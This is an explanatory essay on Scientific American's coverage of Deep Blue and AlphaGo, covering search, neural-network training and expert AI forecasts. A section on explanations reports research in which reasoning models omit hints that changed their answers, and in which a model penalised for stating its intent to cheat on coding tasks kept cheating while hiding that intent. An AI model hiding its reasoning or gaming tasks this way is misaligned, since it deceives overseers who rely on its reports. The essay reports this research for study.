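# Larry Greenemeier's reporting on Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

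## What did Greenemeier write about game-playing AI, and what had happened in the games?

Larry Greenemeier was associate editor of technology at Scientific American, the US popular-science magazine, where he covered computers, robots, biotechnology and military hardware. Before that he covered information security for the trade magazine InformationWeek, according to his World Science Festival biography. In 2016 and 2017 he wrote four pieces on artificial intelligence (AI) that discussed computer victories at chess and Go, either as a main subject or in passing. All four bear on how much such a victory shows about AI in general.

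IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built AlphaGo, which beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo had learned much of what it knew from records of human games, but a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them.

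### The four pieces

Greenemeier's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, a Scientific American blog post dated 10 March 2016 in the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, covers a debate that Intelligence Squared U.S. held in New York the night before. The motion was "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the internet entrepreneur Andrew Keen spoke for it. James Hughes, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Martine Rothblatt, chief executive of the biotech firm United Therapeutics, spoke against it. AlphaGo had just taken a 2–0 lead in a five-game match with the South Korean professional Lee Sedol, and Greenemeier opened with the score, though Lanier was the only debater who mentioned the program. The post appeared on the magazine's blog network with a notice that the views were the author's and not necessarily the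 magazine's.

*AI Is Not out to Get Us*, from October 2016, is an interview with Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Greenemeier spoke to Etzioni at an AI conference in New York, and the magazine printed an edited transcript. Boing Boing reproduced part of it on 24 October in *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016), and PBS News republished the interview the next day. Games are not its main subject, but Etzioni, who was worried that companies were overselling current AI, cited AlphaGo as a real technical achievement that still left most of the problem unsolved.

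Greenemeier's third piece, *20 Years after Deep Blue*, was his second interview. He spoke with Murray Campbell, the AI specialist on the IBM team that built Deep Blue, who was still at IBM Research. This interview too is an edited transcript, and it opens with a few paragraphs of history. The Chess Programming Wiki's list of the magazine's computer chess articles dates it to 2 June 2017, about three weeks after the anniversary of Kasparov's defeat.

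*AI versus AI* is the only ordinary news report among the four. It covers DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero on Wednesday, 18 October 2017, the same day Quanta Magazine (2017) published its own account. Greenemeier drew on a company spokesperson and a company blog post by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and its head of reinforcement learning, David Silver. He went back to Etzioni for an outside researcher's judgement.

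Most of the opinions in these four pieces therefore belong to other people, and Greenemeier's own words are largely introductions, questions and explanation. In two of the pieces, the doubts about general intelligence come from one researcher, Etzioni, which is a narrow base for a view of the whole field.

Greenemeier does not seem to have written a full report on the Lee Sedol match. The debate post is the only item on the match in Scientific American's listing of his articles for early 2016, and the magazine's listing for roughly May to November of that year has no match report. A June article on Facebook's research, *When Will Computers Have Common Sense?*, mentions AlphaGo's win in one sentence. Scientific American covered the opening game by reprinting *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016), a dispatch from DeepMind's VIP room in Seoul by Tanguy Chouard,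 who was an editor at the journal Nature. Two months earlier, the magazine had explained the program at some length in *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, which is not in Greenemeier's listings.

### The matches

| Date and place | Game | Machine | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996, Philadelphia | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | Kasparov won 4–2 |
| May 1997, New York | Chess | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |
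| October 2015, London | Go | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | AlphaGo won 5–0 |
| March 2016, Seoul | Go | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Lee won 4–1 |
| May 2017, Wuzhen | Go | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | AlphaGo Master won 3–0 |

A drawn chess game gives each side half a point, so the match scores look closer than a count of wins. In 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game and drew two others, but Kasparov recovered after his opening loss. Horgan noted that loss in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, for which he interviewed the IBM team three weeks later. In the 1997 rematch, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. Deep Blue then won the sixth and deciding game. By IBM's account, Kasparov conceded that the computer was "far stronger than anybody expected". Campbell told Greenemeier that even going into the last game, he thought the match would end in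 a draw.

The Go results came faster. DeepMind's program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in private, and the company announced the result only in January 2016. Many people had thought a win over a champion was at least ten years away. Even then, two specialists whom Scientific American consulted, David Fotland and Jonathan Schaeffer, predicted that Lee Sedol would beat the program in March. Their caution was reasonable, because Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that runs to nine. Lee was a far harder test, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called him the best player of the last decade. Lee lost the first three games and won the fourth.

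But Ke Jie, not Lee, was ranked first in the world at the time of both matches. That may be why Greenemeier, in *AI versus AI*, dated the end of human supremacy at Go to "earlier this year", meaning 2017, when most accounts would put it in March 2016. Ke played AlphaGo at what DeepMind (2017) called The Future of Go Summit. Few people can have doubted the outcome by then, because around New Year an improved AlphaGo had played 60 fast online games against various opponents and won them all, according to a record of the games kept at CWI, a Dutch research institute.

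DeepMind changed the program between matches, so the name "AlphaGo" alone is ambiguous. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, is not in the table because its published contests were against earlier versions of AlphaGo.

### Go, and the terms that describe the programs

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. A player captures an opposing stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives extra points for moving second.

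A small part of a game is enough to explain the vocabulary. In the diagram, X is a black stone, O is a white stone, and the dots and the letter *a* are empty points. It is Black's turn.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  X  .  .
.  X  O  a  .
.  .  X  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

Black can capture the white stone by playing at *a*. If Black plays somewhere else, White can play at *a*, and the two joined white stones then touch three empty points, so Black would need at least three more moves to capture them. Working this out is a tree search, which means choosing a move by looking ahead through the branching sequences of possible moves and replies. Hassabis told Scientific American that a player has an average of 20 possible moves per turn in chess and 200 in Go. At those averages, looking four turns ahead means considering 160,000 sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

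No computer can follow every line to the end of the game, so a program has to stop somewhere and score how good the position is for one side. The rule it uses to do this is called an evaluation function, and people can write one by hand. A crude one for Go might award a point for each captured stone, and a program using it would always choose *a* for Black. Often that would be a bad move, because one stone is worth little and a move on the far side of the board might secure a large territory. Schaeffer gave a similar explanation of why Go had been hard for computers, saying that a strong chess program needs only a small amount of knowledge, whereas Go depends on a great many patterns that nobody has managed to write down as rules.

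Alternatively, the program can learn how to evaluate positions. During Lee's first game, Chouard saw how useful a good evaluation could be. About three hours in, the commentators could not tell who was ahead, but Hassabis was already confident because DeepMind's technical team could see how AlphaGo scored the position.

AlphaGo's learned judgement came from neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which its makers tune using examples or rewards until its outputs are useful. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of these numbers. For the position above, a network would take in the whole board, point by point, and might return a probability for each possible move, including *a*, or a single estimate of Black's chance of winning.

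One way to tune the numbers is supervised learning, in which the program trains on examples labelled with the right answer. Here an example would be this position labelled with the move a human expert chose, say *a*. Each round of training would raise the probability the network gives to *a*, whether or not the move was good.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of the label, such as a point for a win and a minus point for a loss. The program plays on from the position to the end of the game. If Black wins, training makes Black's choices more likely in future, and if Black loses, less likely. But the capture at *a* may have had nothing to do with a result 150 moves later, so the program needs a very large number of games to separate useful moves from lucky ones. An easy way to get them is self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the program produces its own training games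 by playing both Black and White.

The program's skills depend on its objective function, the quantity its makers train it to increase. If that quantity were captured stones, the program would learn to take the stone at *a* nearly every time. AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win, and a program trained to increase its chance of winning will learn to leave the stone alone when another move helps more. Winning is unusually easy to define in Go because a computer can score every finished game.

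General AI means a system that can do the wide range of mental tasks people can do. Etzioni told Scientific American that a person can play Go, cross a street and cook a decent omelette. He described the AI of 2016 as "narrow savants", each extremely good at one thing. A program that handles a game position perfectly may be unable to read a paragraph about it.

### Why researchers measured AI with games

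Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an article on a chess-playing machine in Scientific American in February 1950, before any of these machines existed. The Chess Programming Wiki lists several more from the following decades, including a 1990 article by Campbell and three colleagues about their own chess computer. According to the write-up of a later Campbell lecture, *The Evolving Role of Games in AI*, researchers long believed that games like chess were the key to understanding intelligence.

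Campbell put it more modestly to Greenemeier, saying that it made sense to use chess as a "measuring stick" for AI because people regard it as a game of strategy, foresight and logic, qualities we associate with intelligence. Chess is also convenient for this purpose because the rules, legal moves and goal are exact and both players can see the whole position, unlike in poker, where the other player's cards are hidden. Go has the same properties, and its games produce a winner more reliably than chess games do, because the bonus for White normally includes half a point, which rules out a tied score. In the first game of the 2017 match, AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie by half a point.

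Before it met Fan Hui, AlphaGo had won all but one of 495 games against the leading Go programs, but professionals could still beat those programs comfortably. Its five games against Fan were a better test of its strength. IBM was also interested in how computers compared with top human players when it hired the Carnegie Mellon students behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in 1989. Campbell recalled that the company wanted to know whether the very best chess players had something special that would stay out of a computer's reach for the foreseeable future. The students thought a computer could reach that level within a few years, while other researchers said it would take decades. A match against the world champion could settle the disagreement in public.

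IBM recalls that people widely saw the 1997 rematch as a symbolic test of whether supercomputers were catching up with human intelligence, but the match could not settle that question. The exact rules and full information that make a game a good test also remove much of what makes ordinary problems hard. Campbell acknowledged this to Greenemeier, saying that in hindsight people say computers naturally do well at chess because it is so well defined. But he added that even with those simplifications, the field had needed 50 years to beat the champion.

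## What did the Deep Blue retrospective say had changed in twenty years?

Greenemeier introduced his interview with Murray Campbell by calling Deep Blue's victory "more evolutionary than revolutionary", and the speeds of the earlier machines support that description. Campbell's colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu began designing the first chip in 1985, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues recalled in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that they built their first machine, ChipTest, from parts worth $1,000 at most. The speeds below come from that article and from Campbell's two interviews with Scientific American.

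| Year | Machine | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | ChipTest | 400,000–500,000 | Won the North American computer championship |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 750,000 | Beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen |
| 1989 | Deep Thought, six processors | Over 2 million | Lost both games to Kasparov |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | About 100 million | Lost the match to Kasparov |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 100–200 million | Won the rematch |

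In 1990 the team expected its next machine to search about a billion positions a second and to play its first game in 1992. They wrote that speed alone might well make it stronger than any human player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, five years after the expected first game, searching at most a fifth as many positions a second as the team had predicted.

Greenemeier's introduction wrongly dates Deep Thought's first tournament win over a grandmaster to 1989, the year it lost to Kasparov. Deep Thought beat Larsen in November 1988, at a Thanksgiving tournament in Long Beach, California. Keene (1988), in *Henceforward*, a chess column in The Spectator, printed the moves that December. The Computer History Museum also gives 1989, and the error doesn't affect anything in the interview.

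### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue divided the work between a general-purpose supercomputer and chips that only played chess. Software on the supercomputer did part of the search and passed positions to the chips, which searched further ahead, scored the resulting positions and sent the scores back. The 1997 machine had 480 of these chips spread over 30 processors, according to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), an MIT thesis on the match.

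The underlying rule, called minimax, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the computer. Suppose the computer is comparing two moves. After the first, the opponent's possible replies lead to scores of 0 and +1, so the move is worth 0. After the second, one reply leads to −1. The opponent could choose that reply, so the computer can drop the second move without checking any others. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. Hsu and colleagues estimated that each extra turn multiplied the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and by about six with it.

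Campbell told Greenemeier that the 1997 machine usually looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead (one move by each side), and sometimes 20 pairs or more in critical lines. Hsu had worked out how to do this for ChipTest by extending the search wherever one side had only one good reply. Stopping every line at the same depth is dangerous because the last move examined may capture a knight, and the search would miss the opponent's recapture on the next move.

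At the end of each line of play, the machine applied its evaluation function, which weighed up to 8,000 factors. The function gave a rook extra credit for standing on an open column, less if an enemy pawn blocked the column, and even less if another piece guarded that pawn. The team set most of this by hand. They also gave the machine a library of about 4,000 opening positions and a database of endgames with five or fewer pieces, which it never needed in the match.

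Grandmasters, above all Joel Benjamin, helped choose the openings and played against the machine to find its weaknesses. They then tried to describe each weakness so that the programmers could address it. Some faults had to stay because the team had built part of the program into the chips.

Campbell said the team roughly doubled the machine's speed with new hardware for the 1997 rematch and taught the chips to recognise more patterns. The added patterns may well have mattered more than the speed. If looking one turn further ahead takes six times as much work, doubling the speed adds less than half a turn. Kasparov's mistakes helped too. Hoekenga recounts that Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and played an opening move out of order in the last.

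### Why the method did not carry over to Go

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, put the number of legal moves at about 35 a turn in chess and 250 in Go. These are higher than the rough averages Hassabis had given Scientific American, but the gap between the games is just as plain:

- Chess, four turns: 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 ≈ 1.5 million lines
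- Go, four turns: 250 × 250 × 250 × 250 ≈ 3.9 billion lines

At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would search the chess lines in less than a hundredth of a second and the Go lines in about 20 seconds. Searching six pairs of moves, or 12 turns, would take centuries in chess without pruning. With pruning, the multiplier is six, which gives about 2.2 billion positions, or 11 seconds of searching. Pruning at its best reduces the multiplier to about its square root. For Go that is 16, so searching 12 turns would take Deep Blue around two weeks for a single move.

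Faster machines could have helped, and Hsu proposed using brute force on Go, as Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reported. But a deep search is of little use without a good way to score the positions at the end of it. Campbell explained this to The Verge in March 2016, in an interview reproduced in techyes' *Deep Blue developer speaks on how to beat Go and crack chess*. He said a fairly good chess player can write a usable evaluation function in a few hours, since counting the pieces is already a decent guide to who is winning. Counting is less useful in Go because both sides usually have about the same number of stones.

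*Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) described Go as a game that programmers still had not mastered 17 years after Kasparov's loss. AlphaGo later overcame this difficulty with a learned evaluation, and it examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### What Campbell thought had changed

When Campbell explained what had changed in the twenty years since Deep Blue, he talked mostly about machine learning. When he joined IBM in 1989, most AI was symbolic, meaning that people wrote the rules. Learning methods for games were too primitive to help much with Deep Blue. Computers were too weak for large neural networks, and nobody saw much benefit in collecting huge data sets that no machine could process. Then computers improved, businesses accumulated data through their ordinary work, and researchers found that combining the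 two produced remarkable results.

The contrast with the 1980s was a little less sharp than this suggests, because Deep Thought had already tuned some of its evaluation automatically. It used supervised learning on a very small scale, adjusting about 120 numbers until the moves it chose matched those in 900 games between masters.

Campbell's main example of progress was IBM's Watson, which beat champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after learning from sources such as Wikipedia. He said the work had since moved on to speech recognition and machine vision.

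AlphaGo, the obvious example, does not appear in the published interview, which came out within days of the Ke Jie match. In 1996 Campbell had told the same magazine that people were so far ahead at Go that it was "just not interesting" as a contest with computers, so it would have been natural to ask him what had happened since. Greenemeier may have done so, since the transcript is edited, but the example of machine learning in the published version is IBM's.

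In another interview, *5 Q's for Murray Campbell, Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM* (New, 2016), Campbell said that machine learning was the most important change since 1997, and he counted Go among its successes. He told IDG, in an interview carried by CIO, that board games had "more or less had their day". He had also told The Verge that AlphaGo's method, applied directly to chess, would probably beat every grandmaster but not the best chess programs.

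Campbell was also Greenemeier's only expert, and he worked for the company whose machine and products he was describing. Greenemeier mentioned Kasparov's accusation of cheating but did not include Kasparov's side, though O'Neill (2017) interviewed Kasparov for New Scientist that same week in *We don't need to lose out to machines*. Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, another anniversary piece, included both Campbell's views and those of Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, who argued that it was clear by the 1970s that the techniques behind strong chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence.

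Campbell was also blunter about the limits of AI in the Live Science article, where he said that computers struggled with common sense, the background knowledge of how the world works that everyone above a certain age has. He came closest to this with Greenemeier when he mentioned "intangibles" in medical diagnosis that are hard to capture in data. Someone who read only the Scientific American interview would learn that chess is unusually well defined, but not how much Campbell thought machines still lacked outside chess.

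### Are people and computers better together?

Campbell learned from Deep Blue that people solve problems by intuition and pattern recognition, while machines solve them by search. He concluded that the two together are better than either alone, "definitely" in chess and also in many real-world problems.

His claim about chess already looked doubtful in 2017. A year earlier, he had told The Verge that a smartphone would probably beat just about anybody in the world. A human partner can improve on a program that strong only by overruling it at the right moments, and a much weaker player will seldom know when to do that. Teams of people and computers did well when each could find moves the other missed, but that advantage must have shrunk as the programs improved.

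*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments on other kinds of work. The results are given in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The team beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

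Results also depended on the task. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams lost ground on decisions and gained on creating content, and the overall loss disappeared when only studies from 2022–23 were counted. A much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), again found a loss, of 0.35, which makes it less likely that the 2022–23 result was a sign of improvement. Results varied widely between studies. Only 171 of the update's effect sizes could test Campbell's claim, because the other comparisons, well over a thousand, didn't measure the AI working alone.

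So Campbell was right that AI usually helps people, but wrong that a person and an AI together usually do better than either alone. One of his own examples shows the difficulty. He told CIO that IBM had a system for recognising skin cancer in photographs that was often more accurate than human experts, but that a doctor who knew the patient might have good reason to reject its advice. This works if the doctor knows something the system does not, but otherwise the doctor is overruling a more accurate system.

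Doctors can also trust the machine too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

Well-organised screening can do much better. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which reported detection results for more than 100,000 women in 2025, radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers than the usual pairs of radiologists, with far fewer readings. That is strong evidence for giving radiologists AI, but the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

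### Watson and the radiologists

Campbell told Greenemeier that Watson was already analysing radiology images and sharing the information with physicians. He had made a similar point to New about Watson and cancer specialists. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health, including its imaging software, to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

The sale counts against Watson as a product, and against relying on Campbell, an IBM employee, to describe it without a second opinion. It is weak evidence against the underlying idea, which the Swedish trial supports, so Campbell was more reliable about where AI would be useful than about which company's AI would be used.

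### Machines that explain themselves

Campbell's last subject was trust. He said neural networks were "black boxes", with millions of adjustable numbers and no good way to explain a recommendation, and that a doctor needs an explanation to know how much weight to give the recommendation. The problem is older than neural networks. During the 1997 match, Kasparov demanded printouts of Deep Blue's analysis. Hoekenga writes that when IBM handed them over afterwards, Kasparov complained that they listed the lines the computer had considered without showing why it chose one. Campbell conceded to CIO that even Deep Blue had no useful way of describing why it made its moves.

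People then supply their own reasons. In the first game, a bug made Deep Blue play a random move. New suggested to Campbell that Kasparov had mistaken the move for a sign of advanced intelligence and lost the match as a result. Campbell later told CIO that this was "just speculation".

As a remedy, Campbell suggested training a system on examples of good explanations. He told CIO that people would work out an understandable reason for each of many decisions, and a program would learn from these pairs to explain new decisions. Today's language models do produce fluent explanations, so in that sense he was right. But the method rewards explanations that people find good, and these may not describe what actually produced the decision. Campbell saw this tension and said researchers wanted explanations that were both true and useful.

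Neither has proved easy. On usefulness, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations did not reliably improve a team's results when the person and the AI were equally accurate.

The best evidence on truth comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions and picked out the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

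Training can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong training pressure, the model stopped writing the intention down but kept cheating. Its reasoning looked better but had become a poorer guide to what it was doing, so the researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning.

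## Did AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol show intelligence or stored human play?

In his March 2016 post, Greenemeier wrote that Lee Sedol was really playing against "the aggregate of 30 million moves" from earlier games between people. The wording is Greenemeier's, though it follows a quotation from Jaron Lanier and could easily be mistaken for his. The claim is about half right, because AlphaGo did learn from roughly 30 million positions from human games. But it also learned from more than 30 million games against itself, which the post does not mention, and it searched ahead at every move.

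### What Lanier argued in the debate

Lanier, who worked at Microsoft Research, made a narrower point, much of it about pay. In the transcript from Open to Debate, as the event's organiser is now called, he said that translation software works only because companies take examples from millions of translators without their knowledge. Go players had contributed to the Go program in the same way. Lanier thought that treating such a program as a free-standing creature hides these people's work, and that companies should pay them for it. He complained more broadly that we "pretend we have something working that we really don't", a habit he called "premature mystery reduction".

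His partner, Andrew Keen, worried more about who would own the technology, and named Google. On the other side, Martine Rothblatt expected machines to reproduce what a human mind does without copying the brain, much as aircraft fly without copying birds. James Hughes agreed with Lanier that AI is collective human intelligence in another form but saw this as a reason to trust it. So nobody on the stage disputed where AlphaGo's knowledge came from.

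Support for the motion rose from 30% to 59% of the audience, and Lanier and Keen won. Greenemeier's post leaves out the result, but the vote is a poor guide to what people thought of AlphaGo, since Keen kept reminding the audience that they were voting on the promises made about AI, not on the technology.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver and colleagues described the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and a stronger descendant of it beat Lee. AlphaGo had two main neural networks: a policy network, which suggested moves, and a value network, which estimated who would win.

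DeepMind first used supervised learning to train the policy network to predict the moves strong players had chosen. The training data was 29.4 million positions from 160,000 of these players' games on KGS, an online Go server where most players are amateurs. On positions it had not seen, the most accurate version matched the human move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program.

DeepMind then copied the policy network and trained the copy by having it play about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After a day of training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

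The value network was harder to train. When the team used the human games, the network memorised who had won each one and judged new positions badly, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then used self-play to generate more than 30 million games and took one position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer relying on memory. This is strong evidence against the idea that AlphaGo judged positions by looking up old games.

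During play, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising moves instead of checking every reply. The search follows one line of play after another from the current position. At each turn in a line, it picks the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is:

score = Q + P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives an obvious move 60% and an unusual one 8%. At first, Q and N are 0 for both moves, so their scores are 0.60 and 0.08, and the search tries the obvious move. If its results average −0.1 over three tries, its score drops to −0.1 + 0.6/4 = 0.05. The unusual move now has the higher score, so the search tries it. If the result is +0.2, its score rises to 0.2 + 0.08/2 = 0.24, and the search will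 keep returning to it.

AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often in its search, so it could choose one that people rarely play, as it did with move 37 in its second game against Lee.

AlphaGo scored the position at the end of each line by averaging two estimates. One came from the value network, and the other from quickly playing the game out with a much simpler program choosing the moves. That program had also learned from people, using 8 million positions from another server, so the human contribution was larger than Greenemeier's figure of 30 million.

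### How much of its strength came from people?

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo and rated the reduced versions on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908.

| Version | Learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone, with no search | Human games | 1,517 |
| Search without the policy network | Human games and self-play | 2,077 |
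| Search without the value network | Human games | 2,416 |
| Complete program, one machine | Human games and self-play | 2,890 |
| Complete program, many machines | Human games and self-play | 3,140 |

The policy network alone is the closest thing in AlphaGo to stored human play. Its rating implies that it would beat Fan about once in 3,000 games. Adding search raised the rating by about 900 points, even in a program that had learned only from human games. The value network added another 474 points, and the complete program won at least 95% of its games against versions with parts removed.

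But removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, more than removing the value network did. AlphaGo also kept using the original policy network in matches, because the improved copy played better by itself but made the whole program weaker. The team attributed this to people considering a wider range of promising moves. So human habits still guided which moves AlphaGo looked at. Lanier was right that there were, as he put it, people behind the curtain, but they account for only part of the program's strength. AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games, so they were a useful shortcut but weren't necessary.

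Lanier's comparison with translation is also weaker than it looks. He told the audience that translation software needs new human examples every day to keep up with events. But the rules of Go don't change, and AlphaGo needed no more games from anyone once it had finished training.

Lanier's argument suits language models much better. They start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and they need new text to stay current. Lanier made this case in The New Yorker in 2023, describing such systems as a form of collaboration among the people whose work goes into them. He has continued to argue the sceptical side in public, including in The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*, where he and the author Nicholas Carr faced the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. The case for crediting and paying people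 doesn't depend on how good the models are. AlphaGo is a reason not to extend it to a claim about their limits, since it started by imitating mostly amateur players and ended up beating professionals.

### Koch's reading of the same match

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science, was far more impressed. He wrote Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* when AlphaGo led 3–1, and declared that an era was over. He thought the program's methods had "startling implications for the future of machine intelligence". He kept both judgements in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, a shorter version he adapted after the match.

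Koch saw nothing genuinely new in the algorithms. He was struck by self-play, which let the program keep improving with no obvious limit and which he suggested might be "the beating heart of any intelligent system". He also guessed that DeepMind would build versions that learned Go from scratch or played several games, and it had done both by the end of 2017.

Koch was less careful about how widely the method could be applied. He wrote that reinforcement learning could work on any problem with enough labelled data, including medical diagnosis and financial markets. But self-play needs a simulator that takes little compute and a rule that scores every finished attempt, not labelled data. The rules of Go provide both. In medicine, nobody can run 30 million patients through treatment to find out which option works best.

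Koch also wrote that extra computing power had improved AlphaGo only marginally, but the version that ran on many machines won 77% of its games against the version that ran on one.

### Etzioni's ten-year-old

Etzioni also left out self-play in his October interview with Scientific American. He said that AlphaGo had learned the right moves by processing 30 million positions, and he contrasted this with how people learn. A student preparing for an exam cannot study 30 million earlier exams marked "successful" or "not successful". Students learn from advice, conversation and books. No program in 2016 could read a chapter and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can.

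A year later, Etzioni (2017) made the same point in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* with a joke about meeting AlphaGo at a party. The program can't play poker, cross the street or even talk about Go.

A contest run by his institute was better evidence than the joke. The institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could take an eighth-grade science test. The questions came from New York's Regents exam, which the institute's own program had already failed, according to Inverse. More than 780 teams competed, and none scored above 60% on the multiple-choice questions.

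Etzioni explained how a program could score even 60%. When asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, it can choose the bat because "iron" and "electricity" appear together more often in its source texts. This is a much better example of Lanier's complaint than AlphaGo is, because the score looks like some knowledge of science when the program may only be counting words.

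The test didn't stay hard for long. In 2019 the institute's own system, Aristo, scored over 90% on the same kind of questions, excluding those with diagrams. It relied heavily on language models, which use deep learning, the technique Etzioni had accused companies of overselling. Today people routinely give a chatbot a whole chapter and ask questions about it.

So Etzioni was right about AlphaGo and the programs of 2016, but he gave no hint that deep learning would overcome the problem within three years. His point about how people learn has held up better, because a language model still trains on far more text than any child could read. Language models learned to read mainly from human writing, as Lanier's argument would suggest, and not by self-play, Koch's favourite idea.

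### Was human-level AI at least 25 years away?

Etzioni also said in the interview that he thought human-level AI was at least 25 years off. He based this on his own survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are senior researchers in the field. He said he asked them when a computer would be as smart as people "in the broad sense". Nobody chose the next 10 years, 67% chose 25 years or more, and 25% said never.

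AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the original question, which asked about superintelligence rather than human-level AI. It used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Human-level AI is a lower bar, so a researcher could expect it within 15 years and still answer "more than 25" about superintelligence. The survey therefore does not support the 25-year minimum for human-level AI. It was also small, with replies from 80 of the 193 fellows. Of those, 54 said more than 25 years, 20 said never, and six chose 10 to 25 years, an answer Etzioni didn't mention in the interview.

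Etzioni had already used the survey results in MIT Technology Review to argue that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had no question about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, but he was worried. They added that nobody would ignore climate change just because its worst effects were decades away.

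They were right, since you can't tell how dangerous something will be from a forecast of when it will arrive. Etzioni did not answer this point in his published response. He apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

By 2020 Etzioni was relying less on dates and argued that certain advances, which he called canaries, would come before human-level AI and leave ample time to prepare. That is reassuring only if the canaries appear long before human-level AI does. In 2023 a group of 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar group had estimated in 2022.

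### Beating superhuman programs by playing badly

Lanier's warning about things that only seem to work turned out to apply to Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained opponents in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, solely to beat it.

One opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule about passing stopped it completely. A second opponent led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits (passes of its search) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games.

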